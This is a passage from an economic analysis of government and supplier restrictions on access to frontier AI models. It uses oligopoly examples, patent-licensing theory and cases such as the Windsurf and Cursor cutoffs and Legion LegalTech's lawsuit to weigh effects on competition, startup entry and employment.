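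The OECD (2026) found a similar pattern across its member countries in 2025, when 52.0% of large firms and 17.4% of small ones used AI. By industry, the shares were 57.3% in information and communication technology and 36.8% in professional and scientific services. Use grew fastest in industries that had been behind, such as hotels and restaurants (up 62.5% in a year) and construction (up 59.1%), partly because few of their firms had used AI before.

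Many firms that are allowed to use the best public models don't, and those that do often use them narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on Census Bureau data, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. An approved firm that gives a restricted model to only one department will learn less from its head start than the length of the lead suggests. Some excluded firms won't switch to the model when access opens, so their disadvantage will outlast the restriction.

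Early and late adopters are hard to compare because they often differed before they adopted AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that, among US public companies, ChatGPT Enterprise customers had median revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million at other companies. Firms that had spent more on organization and research before 2022 were also more likely to become customers later. Such firms might have grown faster even without AI. If better firms grow by 5% a year and others by 3%, and the better ones adopt AI first, they will be 17% ahead after eight years even if AI has no effect. That is most of the 19.5% in Babina and colleagues' study. Their checks make it unlikely that earlier differences between firms explain their whole result, but most studies of early adopters have no such checks.

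With a government list, officials choose the early adopters. They mainly look for firms that matter to security and infrastructure, whereas firms that adopt early by choice tend to be the ones that expect the most from AI. An electric utility that gets a model to protect its control systems may have little other use for it, so it would gain less than a typical early adopter. A large software company might gain more, since Babina and colleagues found the strongest growth at firms that were already large. In both cases, approved firms would probably be ahead of excluded ones in a later comparison partly because they were bigger and richer to begin with.

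The mix of excluded firms changes even more. Late adopters are mostly firms with little interest or skill when adoption is voluntary, but when officials decide who gets access, they also include eager and capable firms that will start using the model the day it goes on sale. These firms should catch up faster than the late adopters in these studies did.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose that a restricted model gives an approved firm an edge worth 1% of sales while it lasts, roughly the size suggested by studies of how faster work reaches customers. Over a three-month lead, the edge is worth a quarter of 1%, or 0.25% of a year's sales. If it vanishes when access opens, that is the whole gain. If part of it survives and then fades, the total is

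total gain = *e* × (*L* + *s* × *h* ÷ ln 2)

Here *e* is the edge, *L* is the length of the lead in years, *s* is the share of the edge that survives the opening, and *h* is the time in years that the surviving part takes to halve. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, gives the total of the shrinking edge over all later years. With a 1% edge and a three-month lead, if the whole edge survives and then halves every six months, the total is 1% × (0.25 + 0.5 ÷ 0.69), or about 0.97% of a year's sales. About three quarters of that comes after the restriction ends.

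| What happens when access opens | Total gain, as a share of one year's sales |
|---|---|
| The edge vanishes | 0.25% |
| A fifth survives and halves every six months | 0.39% |
| Half survives and halves every six months | 0.61% |
| All of it survives and halves every six months | 0.97% |
| All of it survives and halves every two years | 3.1% |
| All of it is new subscriptions, and 15% of them end each year | 6.4% |

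For most firms, the total is most likely between 0.25% and 0.4%. It would reach 0.97% only if an excluded firm gained nothing at first from buying the same model, and none of the evidence suggests that. On the day access opens, the firm gets whatever part of the early firms' advantage came from the model, and its practice with earlier models should give it much of the rest. Nobody has measured how much of the advantage lasts, so the one-fifth in the table is a guess. At a company with $1 billion in sales, assuming that a fifth lasts rather than none raises the total from $2.5 million to $3.9 million.

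Firms whose edge brings in long-term customers could gain far more. The 6.4% in the last row is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that the whole edge consists of new subscribers and that competitors never win them back early. But even if new subscribers made up only a tenth of the edge, they would add about 0.6% of a year's sales, more than twice what the firm earned from the edge during the lead.

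Repeated leads add up in the same way. A firm that got a new model three months early every year would gain about 0.39% of its sales each year if a fifth of its advantage survived each time access opened to the excluded firms. If the whole advantage survived and then halved every six months, the firm would gain 0.97% a year, almost as much as if the excluded firms never got the models.

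## Prices, market shares and profits when only some rivals have the better model

When only some competitors have a better model, part of their gain comes out of the excluded firms' profits. An excluded firm can lose money even though it works as well as before, because its rivals cut prices and take its customers. Customers gain, but less than if every firm had the model. These conclusions come from economic theory, because nobody seems to have measured prices or market shares among approved and excluded firms.

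### Four firms and one better model

Suppose that four firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. A unit costs 40 to make, or 30 with the restricted model. Selling one more unit brings in the price but also lowers the price of every unit the firm sells by 1. A firm therefore expands until its output equals its margin, the price minus its unit cost, and its profit is that number squared. Adding up the four outputs gives

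price = (100 + the sum of the four unit costs) ÷ 5

Without the model, the price is (100 + 160) ÷ 5 = 52, and each firm makes 12 units and earns 144. If two firms get the model, the price falls to 48. Each approved firm then makes 18 units and earns 324, while each excluded firm makes 8 and earns 64.

| Approved firms | Price | Profit of each approved firm | Profit of each excluded firm | Gain in total surplus | Value of the last place filled |
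|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | – | 144 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 222 | 256 |
| 2 | 48 | 324 | 64 | 400 | 224 |
| 3 | 46 | 256 | 36 | 534 | 192 |
| 4 | 44 | 196 | – | 624 | 160 |

Total surplus is the firms' profits plus what customers save by paying less than the product is worth to them. Giving the model to two of the four firms raises total surplus by 400 units, compared with 624 if all four had it. The two approved firms gain 180 each and customers gain 200, but the two excluded firms lose 160 between them. The approved firms' combined market share rises from 50% to 69%. If all four firms had the model, customers would gain 416 and each firm would gain 52. Each approved firm would therefore lose 128 of its 180 gain if the list opened to everyone, so it has good reason to oppose a longer list.

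The cost advantage in this example is 25%, far more than most firms would get from a better model. The rough estimate of a 1% productivity gap between approved and excluded firms implies that approved firms have a unit cost of 39.6 instead of 40. With two approved firms, the price then falls only from 52 to 51.84. Each approved firm earns 149.8 and each excluded firm 140.2. The 1% cost difference leads to a profit difference of almost 7% because the approved firms also take some of their rivals' sales. That profit difference equals about 1.5% of a firm's sales.

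The result also depends on how firms compete. If the four sold identical products and competed only on price, they would all initially charge 40 and make no profit. A single approved firm could then charge just under 40, take the whole market and make a profit of almost 600. But if a second firm got the model, the two would undercut each other down to 30 and neither would make a profit. When products differ a lot, firms take few customers from each other, so an excluded firm loses less.

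All these figures are for a market where firms have already adjusted their output and prices, so they apply better to a lead of many months than to a 13-day preview.

### Why a place is worth more than the model

In the four-firm example, joining the list always raises a firm's output by 8 units, since its unit cost falls by 10 and the price by 2. A firm that would otherwise make *q* units therefore gains (*q* + 8)² − *q*² in profit. An excluded firm makes 12 units when no rival has the model, 10 when one does, 8 when two do and 6 when all three do, which gives the values 256, 224, 192 and 160 in the table. Hernández-Murillo and Llobet (2002), in *Patent Licensing Revisited*, explain the decline in general terms. Each additional license lowers prices, which reduces profits more for firms that have the technology than for those that don't.

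The fourth firm would pay up to 160 for its place, even though it is only 52 better off than before the model existed. The other 108 is the loss it avoids, because its profit would fall from 144 to 36 if it stayed out while its three rivals had the model. A company's eagerness to get on a list is therefore poor evidence of how useful the model is, since the company may mostly fear being the only one without it.

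Places can be worth more when their number is fixed. Creane's *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses* uses the same kind of model for a lab that auctions licenses. When a firm loses the auction, a rival gets the license instead. In the four-firm example with two places, a firm compares a profit of 324 with a place to 64 without one, so it would bid 260. It would pay only 224 to join a list that already had one member. An official who limits a list to a set number of companies creates the same contest, except that companies lobby instead of bidding.

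The value of access also depends on which firms are on the list. If 20 approved customers came from 20 different industries, each would be the only one in its market with the model, like the firm that earns 400. If the list included all four rivals in an industry, none would gain an edge over the others. Glasswing's named partners included direct competitors, such as AWS, Google and Microsoft in cloud computing, but only one bank, JPMorganChase.

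### When a seller prefers a short list

Economists studied this problem in the 1980s for patents, where an inventor decides how many competing firms may use a cheaper way of producing something. *How to License Intangible Property* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) found that the inventor typically licenses fewer firms than would be best for society, and that firms outside a joint research venture end up worse off because of the invention. In the four-firm example, an inventor who auctioned licenses would collect 300 for one, 520 for two and 660 for three. To supply all four firms, it would have to charge the ordinary value of the last license, 160 each, and would collect 640. It would therefore leave one firm out to earn 20 more, which would reduce total surplus by 90.

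Selling to only one firm pays in a much narrower case. *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (Kamien and Tauman, 1986) showed that it pays only when the innovation is "drastic", meaning that its owner could charge a monopoly price and still undercut rivals' costs. The model in the example isn't drastic. A monopolist with a unit cost of 30 would charge 65, well above rivals' unit cost of 40, and even a unit cost of zero would lead to a price of 50. For most work, a restricted model is much further from drastic than the one in the example, though it could come close where it does something no public model can.

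How a seller charges also affects how many firms it wants to supply. Sen and Tauman (2007), in *General licensing schemes for a cost-reducing innovation*, found that an inventor who can combine a fixed fee with a royalty, a charge per unit sold, licenses practically all firms. AI companies mostly charge by the token, which resembles a royalty. If the supplier in the example charged 10 per unit of output, each approved firm would pay it 120, so it would earn more with every firm it added. An AI company that sells only access and charges by the token therefore has little commercial reason to want a short list of approved firms.

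Approving more firms isn't always better, however, because part of what a firm gains from approval comes from its rivals' sales, which is no gain to society. The second approved firm gains 224, but total surplus rises by only 178. Creane shows that this can lead too many firms to adopt a technology when adoption is expensive. If each firm had to spend 200 to reorganize its work around the model, the second firm would still adopt it and gain 24, while society would lose 22. But modest model upgrades probably cost far less relative to what they bring in.

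### When the supplier is also a competitor

AI companies sell access to their models and also use them in their own products. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own, Claude Code, while Google puts its Gemini models into search and email. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) warned in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that such a company may limit what its customers can do to favor its own products. Economists call it vertical foreclosure when a supplier denies or degrades an input that its customers need to compete with it.

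An AI company usually has better access to its own models than anyone else. It can plan a product around a model's abilities months before other companies know what those abilities are, so in any market it enters, it is in much the same position as the single approved firm in the example. Restrictions limit this advantage somewhat, because the company can't put a model it isn't allowed to release into a public product. Its engineers may still be able to use the model to build that product, though.

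Owning the model isn't by itself a reason to refuse competitors. If the AI company is one of the four firms and keeps the model to itself, it earns 400. If it supplies the other three for a fixed fee of 160 each, it earns 196 from its own product and 480 in fees, or 676 in total. If it instead charges them 10 per unit of output, their costs stay at 40, and it earns 400 from its own product and 300 from them, or 700 in total. Everyone then has access, but the competitors gain nothing and the price is 50, as if they had been excluded. This matters for token prices because an AI company bears only the cost of running the model for its own product, while competitors pay the list price.

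A firm has more reason to keep the better model to itself when its advantage is very large. In *On the Licensing of Innovations*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) studied two competing producers, one of which has an invention, and found that the owner tends to license minor inventions but not major ones. With a major invention, the owner would earn more by dominating the market than the two firms could earn together if both used the invention.

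### Besanson's model of foreclosure

Suppliers can also harm competitors without refusing them or raising prices, by giving them slower or less reliable service. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, describe a pattern of "open early / closed late," in which a supplier offers generous terms until customers depend on it and then tightens them. In April, Besanson (2026) published a formal model under the same main title. One AI company sells access to rival application makers and has an application of its own. The quality of rival *i*'s application is

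*Q*<sub>i</sub> = *αq*<sub>i</sub> + (1 − *α*)*e*<sub>i</sub>

Here *q*<sub>i</sub> is the quality of the AI service the rival receives, from 0 to 1, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is the work it puts into its own product. The weight *α* is how much the application depends on the AI, which Besanson puts at 0.7 to 0.8 for coding and 0.4 to 0.5 for creative writing. With *α* at 0.75, lowering the service from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the application's quality by 0.15. The rival would have to raise *e*<sub>i</sub> by 0.6 to make up for it.

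The AI company gives its own application better service than its rivals' if

*αm*<sub>U</sub>*s*<sub>U</sub>[(1 − *s*<sub>U</sub>) + *s*] > *pρη* ÷ *q*<sub>i</sub>

The left side is what the company gains by winning users for its own application, where *m*<sub>U</sub> is its profit margin on that application, *s*<sub>U</sub> its market share and *s* the share of each rival. The right side is the access fees it loses when rivals leave. This loss depends on the price of access *p*, the probability *ρ* that a rival uses the service, and *η*, which measures how strongly that probability responds to quality. A company has more reason to discriminate if its application is profitable and has a large market share, and less if it earns a lot from selling access or its customers can easily leave. The difference in quality between its own service and its rivals' is the left side minus the right side,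 divided by *γ*, which measures how fast the cost of better service rises.

In an extension, customers have built their products around one AI company and would have to pay to switch. If a customer could earn 95 with another supplier but would spend 15 on switching, the AI company can worsen its service until the customer earns only 80. Besanson mentions developers' complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse before Opus 4.7 came out. Anthropic denied deliberately moving computing power elsewhere. Besanson treats the episode as something to investigate rather than as evidence, since ordinary capacity shortages would look the same from outside.

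### How far to trust the model

Besanson's logic is sound, but the numbers don't match the formula. Besanson concludes that Google has the strongest incentive to discriminate, with a quality difference of about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's own values for Google (*α* = 0.8, *m*<sub>U</sub> = 0.4, 20 rivals, *p* = 0.15, *ρ* = *η* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1), the left side of the formula is at most 0.084, whatever Google's market share, and the right side is at least 0.0375, so the quality difference can't be more than 0.05. The model also determines the quality that rivals get, which is about 0.19 with these values. This raises the right side to about 0.2, more than twice the left side, so Google would have no reason to discriminate.

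The ranking of companies has a similar problem because it depends heavily on how many products each company controls, which the formula leaves out. At equal market shares, the formula would give OpenAI a stronger incentive than Google. Besanson describes the results as a comparison under stated assumptions, not as estimates, and lists the source of each value. Most of the values are judgments or inferences. The paper's estimate that discrimination costs users $35 billion to $95 billion a year relies on the same quality differences, which nobody had measured when the paper came out.

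The model also has only one AI company, although Besanson acknowledges that customers can choose between at least three and that some use software that switches between them. When alternatives are available, a supplier that gives poor service loses customers quickly, so *η* is high and discrimination is less profitable. The model therefore suits a customer that has built a product around one supplier's special features, but not one that can easily switch to a competitor.

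For restricted models, Besanson multiplies exclusivity by the tier gap, measured here as the difference between the restricted and public models' scores divided by the restricted model's score. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 gives a gap of 16.5 ÷ 57.2, or 0.29. Besanson put Glasswing's exclusivity at 0.95, so the product is 0.27, within the paper's range of 0.24 to 0.38. On the test of rewriting programs in another language, where the two models were almost level, the product is only 0.02. The product is a useful reminder that a restriction matters little if either factor is near zero. For example, the GPT-5.6 Sol preview excluded almost everyone, but the model was barely better than what they could already buy.

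The calculation has two weaknesses as a measure of harm to competition. First, the tier gap depends on where a test's scale begins, so the calculation means little for an index without a natural zero, such as Epoch AI's. Second, exclusivity counts all paying customers, whether or not they compete with each other. A list of 20 firms from one industry and a list of 20 from different industries have the same exclusivity but very different effects on competition.

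Besanson also claims that an AI company always gains from excluding more customers when it has a better restricted model, and that its rents last until it chooses to release the model. The proof leaves out the fees the company would lose from excluded customers. In the four-firm example, the AI company does better by excluding its rivals only if it can't charge them much for access. The company also doesn't fully control how long its lead lasts, since a competitor can catch up, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 on most general abilities.

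### Restricting for security or for profit

A government that limits access for security reasons earns nothing from the market it distorts, but the damage to excluded firms is the same. In the four-firm example, limiting the model to two firms reduces total surplus by 224 units, whoever chooses the firms. Besanson counts the harm that a restriction prevents as a benefit, so the limit is worth having if it prevents more than 224 units of expected damage. If attackers can do the same things with models already on sale, as Anthropic argued in June, the 224 units are lost with no security benefit.

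A supplier that restricted access to protect its own products would exclude its closest competitors, supply firms in other markets, and hold back the most commercially useful abilities. One that restricted access for security would include competitors that run important systems and hold back only dangerous abilities. Glasswing looks more like a security measure because Anthropic gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI products, and limited its use to finding and fixing flaws. The Sol preview can't be judged this way because OpenAI didn't name its customers.

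The two motives can also mix. Because AI companies help the government choose the trusted partners, they could leave out competitors without anyone in government intending it. Officials who know a lot about hacking may not notice that the list covers only one of two rival payroll-software companies.

### Windsurf and Cursor

The two best-known cases of an AI company cutting off a customer involve coding tools. In mid-2025, Anthropic ended Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler, an Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival might buy.

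On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the end date. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service because Musk's companies had broken them before. It also refused to supply its next model, Astra, citing a new level of accountability as AI becomes more capable.

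In both cases, the customer had joined or was about to join a competing AI developer. In Besanson's model, by contrast, the supplier harms independent companies that compete with its application. OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, including a period when it sold its own coding tool. The Cursor case is better evidence that AI companies withhold models from each other than that they squeeze out independent customers. But OpenAI cited trust and safety for a decision that also hurt a competitor, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

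The damage to Cursor was probably small. Its cofounder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Cursor also had Grok 4.5, a model it had released with SpaceX's AI business in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, but Cursor didn't depend on a single supplier. A smaller company that had built its product around one model would have been hurt much more.

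SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may change which models Cursor's users can choose. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a merger between an AI developer and a company that builds on its model removes the fee between them, so they invest more in adapting the model. But it also commits the application to the developer's own model, even if a competitor's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits customers when experience with one model makes the developer's next one much easier to adapt, but it can hurt them when that experience helps little. Cursor had appealed to programmers because they could choose among many companies' models, and each supplier that leaves makes it less useful to those who valued that choice.

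## Whether new firms can still enter

An approval list can keep new companies out of a market without anyone rejecting them, because founders who expect a refusal or a long wait may never start. The 2026 lists have probably deterred few founders, since the lists were short-lived and most startups can manage with public models. The likely exceptions are startups whose products need an ability that only the restricted model has. Nobody seems to have counted the companies that were never founded because of a list, and a count would be hard to make because such companies leave no record.

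### The founder's decision

Suppose the fourth firm in the earlier four-firm example is a startup that doesn't exist yet. The other three are established companies that have the restricted model and a unit cost of 30. With the model, the startup would earn 196. Without it, the startup's unit cost would be 40 and it would earn 36. Starting the company costs 100.

If anyone can buy the model, the founder gains 96 by entering and does so. A founder who is sure to be denied access would lose 64 by entering, and so stays out. Before the model existed, the same founder would have gained 144 and entered, so giving a better model only to established companies can keep new firms out of a market they would previously have entered.

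Most founders would be unsure. If *p* is the chance of approval and *a* is the cost of applying, entry pays when

36 + 160*p* > 100 + *a*

The founder needs a 40% chance of approval if applying is free and a 50% chance if it costs 16. Customers also lose when the founder stays out, because the price is 47.50 with three firms instead of 44 with four. Each established company then earns 306 instead of 196.

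A new company's real chance of approval is probably far below 40%, because it has no record to vet. For Glasswing's June expansion, Anthropic sought makers of widely used software, and a startup has few or no customers. OpenAI gave the government the names of customers for GPT-5.6 Sol and got feedback on them, according to Fortune (2026). A startup that OpenAI had never noticed had no way onto the list. *The Inference Bottleneck* counts more than 300,000 Anthropic business customers this spring, so Glasswing's first 50 or so partners were about one in 6,000. That puts exclusivity above 99.9%, compared with the paper's figure of 95%.

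Applying also costs small companies more relative to their size. The actual cost is unknown because the government list has no public application form. If a security audit and legal advice cost $100,000, that would be 0.01% of sales for a company with $1 billion in revenue, but 5% of funding for a startup that has raised $2 million. Large companies can also prepare better. Stan reported that officials generally left out smaller and open-source AI companies when they previewed their review framework in August.

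Waiting is expensive for a company with nothing else to sell. Ten employees at $15,000 a month each cost $450,000 over three months, or 15% of a $3 million investment. A 13-day wait like the one for Sol costs about $65,000, or 2%. Few founders would give up over that, but they don't know in advance how long the wait will be.

Investors should pay less for a startup that faces this uncertainty, and they can't easily spread the risk. The June 12 letter took Fable 5 away from every customer on the same day, so an investor with ten startups that depended on it would have seen all ten suffer together. There is little evidence that investors actually pay less. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calling the restrictions "hugely bearish," but that concern was about the value of the AI companies themselves. Mark Pincus, who has invested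 in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

While a startup waits for access, an approved rival can release its product first. If the rival's customers find switching tedious, the startup has to offer them something clearly better to win them over.

Founders may also worry that an AI company will offer good terms now and worse ones once they depend on it. This threat gives them a good reason to build on a different supplier, but a much weaker reason to stay out of the market. Besanson overstates the danger by concluding that it deters entry whenever the supplier will later take more than the startup earns in the first period. Suppose the startup earns 10 at first, and the supplier then worsens its service until the startup earns 80 a period instead of 95. The supplier takes 15, which is more than 10, but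 the startup is still better off than if it had never opened.

### Selling the model's abilities or just using them

A list does little to keep out startups that use AI only for internal work, such as bookkeeping or writing their own code. If the productivity gap is 1%, which is a rough estimate, the fourth firm in the example earns about 146 with the restricted model and 138 without it. The list then changes the founder's decision only if starting the company costs between 138 and 146. With the example's original 25% cost advantage, that range is 36 to 196.

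A startup that sells a product built on the model can be much closer to the second case, because customers pay for what the model can do. Many venture-backed startups are of this kind. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a startup incubator, were built around AI from the start, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler. Nearly all of them depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Training their own model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

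Even for these companies, the gap matters only if the restricted ability is what they sell. A startup that sells automated security testing competes on the one ability in which Mythos Preview was far ahead. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Anthropic limited the partners to finding and fixing software flaws, but that work is close to what a security company sells. Startups can also seek access by applying to Anthropic's verification program for security work.

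A startup that drafts contracts or prepares tax returns relies on abilities in which public models were nearly as good as restricted ones, and it can win customers with better templates or software that is easier to use.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the Fable 5 customer that sued over the June 12 letter, is a small company of this kind. It is based in San Jose and sells software that drafts legal documents and helps lawyers manage cases. Its developers include Canadian citizens working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On June 23, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and arguing that a company can't regain competitive ground lost during a suspension.

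MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported that the complaint called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform." But Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* pointed out that the model had been available for only a little over three days. Legion had run its business on other models until June 9 and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The developers Hua followed went back to it and opened no fewer pull requests during the suspension. Legion's competitors had also lost Fable 5, because Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. Legion lost time and probably had to redo some work, but it seems unlikely to have lost much ground to competitors.

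The letter would have hurt Legion more if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. Competitors with only American staff would have kept access to the model, while Legion's Canadian developers could not have used it. A large company can move the affected work to other employees, but a startup may have nobody else who can do it.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. Apparently no court ruled on whether Commerce had the power to issue the directive. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that until there are clear rules, "every company building on American AI faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption." The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and a founder can't count on a court to rule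 that quickly.

### Older permission systems

Economists have studied what happens to entry when firms need permission and when the requirement ends. India is the best-known case. From 1951, a company there needed a government license to open a factory, expand one substantially, add a new product or move. The government dropped the requirement for about a third of industries in 1985 and for most of the rest in 1991.

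Aghion, Burgess and colleagues (2008), in *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, followed manufacturing industries in 16 Indian states from 1980 to 1997. The number of factories rose in industries once they no longer needed licenses, but their output did not clearly rise on average. Output grew faster in states whose labor laws favored employers than in states whose laws favored workers. A startup that gets access to a restricted model may similarly still lack the data, customers or money it needs to grow.

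Like an AI access list, the Indian system had officials decide case by case, and big business groups were better at getting licenses. An official inquiry in the 1960s found that some groups had applied for licenses they did not need in order to keep competitors out. Firms could do the same with an AI list that has a fixed number of places. But an Indian company without a license could not operate at all, and the system lasted more than 30 years, whereas an American startup without a restricted model has to use a slightly worse one, so far for a few weeks. The Indian case therefore supports the direction of the effect but is little guide to its size.

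France has required approval for large new stores since the 1970s. Regional boards decide, and their members have included local shopkeepers, who had an interest in refusing. *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?* (Bertrand and Kramarz, 2002) compared approval rates across regions and years and found that stricter boards led to more concentrated retail markets. AI companies that nominate firms for a government access list have a similar conflict of interest when a prospective customer also competes with them.

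A US antitrust case provides evidence on the opposite policy, in which a government forces a company to open up its technology. In 1956, the Bell telephone company settled the case by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents from elsewhere. Citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies.

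The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, Bell still controlled the equipment market, so a new company could use the patents but had few customers to sell to. By the same reasoning, opening a restricted model to everyone would help startups most in industries where the AI company has no product of its own, such as logistics or farming, and less in coding tools, where Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own.

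Bell's patents also gave other companies something more secure than access to a model. Bell could not take back what a company had learned from a patent, whereas an AI company can end access in a day. The study counted later inventions, not new firms, so the 17% is not an estimate of how much open access would raise entry.

### Generative AI and new firms

An access list can only prevent entry that the restricted model would have caused, so it matters how many new firms AI creates. The most direct estimate comes from *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compares small areas of China that had many AI specialists when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with areas that had few. By the end of 2024, the areas with more specialists had gained more new firms. The increase came entirely from small firms and accounted for 6% of new firms nationwide. First-time founders responded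 most strongly.

Areas with many AI specialists might have gained firms anyway, because investors became interested in AI at the same time. OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in China, so many of the founders in the study must have used Chinese chatbots, which were weaker at the time, or found a way around the restriction. If AI made it easier for them to start companies, it did not have to be the best AI available.

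Total US business applications show no obvious effect from AI. According to the Census Bureau, they rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and were about 5.2 million in 2024. Most applications never lead to a company with employees, so an increase among software startups could easily go unnoticed in these totals.

The evidence on whether AI helps small firms catch up is mixed. American startups with more exposure to generative AI grew faster after ChatGPT appeared, but large firms still use AI more than small ones. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found no clear average effect in the Kenyan trial of a GPT-4 assistant. Businesses that were already doing well gained about 15%, while those doing badly lost about 8%. The weaker businesses had asked for help with harder problems.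 More entry also doesn't always mean more competition, as the surge in new iPhone apps did not lead people to use new apps more.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an access list reduces entry. In Merali's experiment with office workers, a year of progress in models was worth roughly a tenth as much as having AI at all. If entry responds in the same proportion, being a year behind would reduce the number of new firms by 0.6%, a tenth of the Chinese study's 6%. A 13-day preview of a slightly better model would have a far smaller effect, and most of the affected founders would start a little later instead of giving up. The estimate applies Chinese data to another country and assumes that founding a company responds to AI the way office work does, so it is useful only as a rough guide to the size of the effect. It also leaves out startups that need an ability no public model has.

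### Reasons to expect little harm

The access lists have been short-lived so far. The Sol preview lasted 13 days, and OpenAI expected to add customers within a week. Any startup can now buy access to the general abilities of the strongest released models.

Many developers don't choose the strongest model even when they can. Axios reported in June that Chinese open-weight models held several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, as customers tried to cut costs. A startup that uses a cheaper model for most of its work loses little when it can't get the strongest one.

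Restrictions may create openings for new companies. After June, businesses knew that a model could disappear overnight, which made software that switches between suppliers more useful. Excluded firms may also pay for tools that get better results from public models. Mosk found something similar in security, where outside researchers who had worked on the Glasswing firms' code began finding more flaws in other companies' code. There seems to be no evidence yet that anyone founded a company because of an access list, and approved firms could sell the same tools.

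Much of this reassurance depends on startups keeping access to good open-weight models, which they use when closed models are too expensive or unavailable. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July nearly 200 startups, including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, wrote to Trump and other officials to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies have an interest in cheap models, and nobody has checked their estimate. But they organized to keep open-weight models, which suggests that they worried more about losing them than about waiting for the best models.

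## Jobs and wages at approved and excluded firms

A better AI model lets an approved firm do the same work with fewer people, but it can also help the firm win customers from excluded firms and so need more staff to serve them. Theory and evidence from factory robots suggest that over several years approved firms may add jobs, while excluded firms lose more jobs than approved firms add. If approved firms get access only weeks or months earlier, they are more likely to hire slightly fewer junior staff, and the effect on pay is probably too small for most workers to notice. The access lists are too recent and too secret for anyone to have studied jobs at the firms on them, so these conclusions are inferred from theory and from research on robots and generative AI in general.

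The French Treasury weighs the same two forces in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) and concludes that existing studies can't yet determine their total effect. For access lists, that total matters less than which firms gain jobs and which lose them.

### Fewer hours per unit, more units sold

In the four-firm example, the restricted model cuts the cost of a unit from 40 to 30. If all of that cost is labor, a unit takes 40 hours of work without the model and 30 with it. Before the model existed, each firm made 12 units and used 480 hours.

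When two firms get the model, each makes 18 units in 540 hours. That is 12.5% more hours than before, because their sales rise by 50% while their hours per unit fall by 25%. The two excluded firms still need 40 hours per unit and now sell only 8 units each, so their hours fall by a third, to 320. Total hours in the industry fall by about 10%, from 1,920 to 1,720, even though customers buy 52 units instead of 48.

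| Approved firms | Hours at each approved firm | Hours at each excluded firm | Hours in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 480 | 1,920 |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 540 | 320 | 1,720 |
| 3 | 480 | 240 | 1,680 |
| 4 | 420 | – | 1,680 |

An approved firm adds jobs only by taking sales from firms without the model. With three approved firms, each of the three employs as many people as before. With all four approved, each uses 420 hours of labor, 12.5% fewer than at the start. The total loss is then 240 hours, compared with 200 when only two firms are approved, but it is spread evenly across the four firms.

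The result changes if the model saves only labor and labor is only part of the cost. If labor accounts for 20 of the original unit cost of 40, each firm starts with 240 hours of labor. A model that saves 10 hours per unit halves the labor in each unit, so each approved firm's hours fall by 25%, to 180, even though its sales rise by 50%. Each excluded firm's hours fall by a third, to 160. A company whose main expense is rent, materials or computing power may therefore cut jobs even as it takes customers from its rivals.

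The effects are much smaller with a 1% productivity gap, the rough estimate for most kinds of work. An approved firm with 1,000 employees would eventually add about 10, and an excluded firm of the same size would lose about 13. Either firm could easily miss a change that small among its ordinary resignations and hires.

### Factories with and without robots

Industrial robots are a good test of this theory because some manufacturers bought them years before their competitors did. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots, but these were large firms with about 20% of manufacturing jobs.

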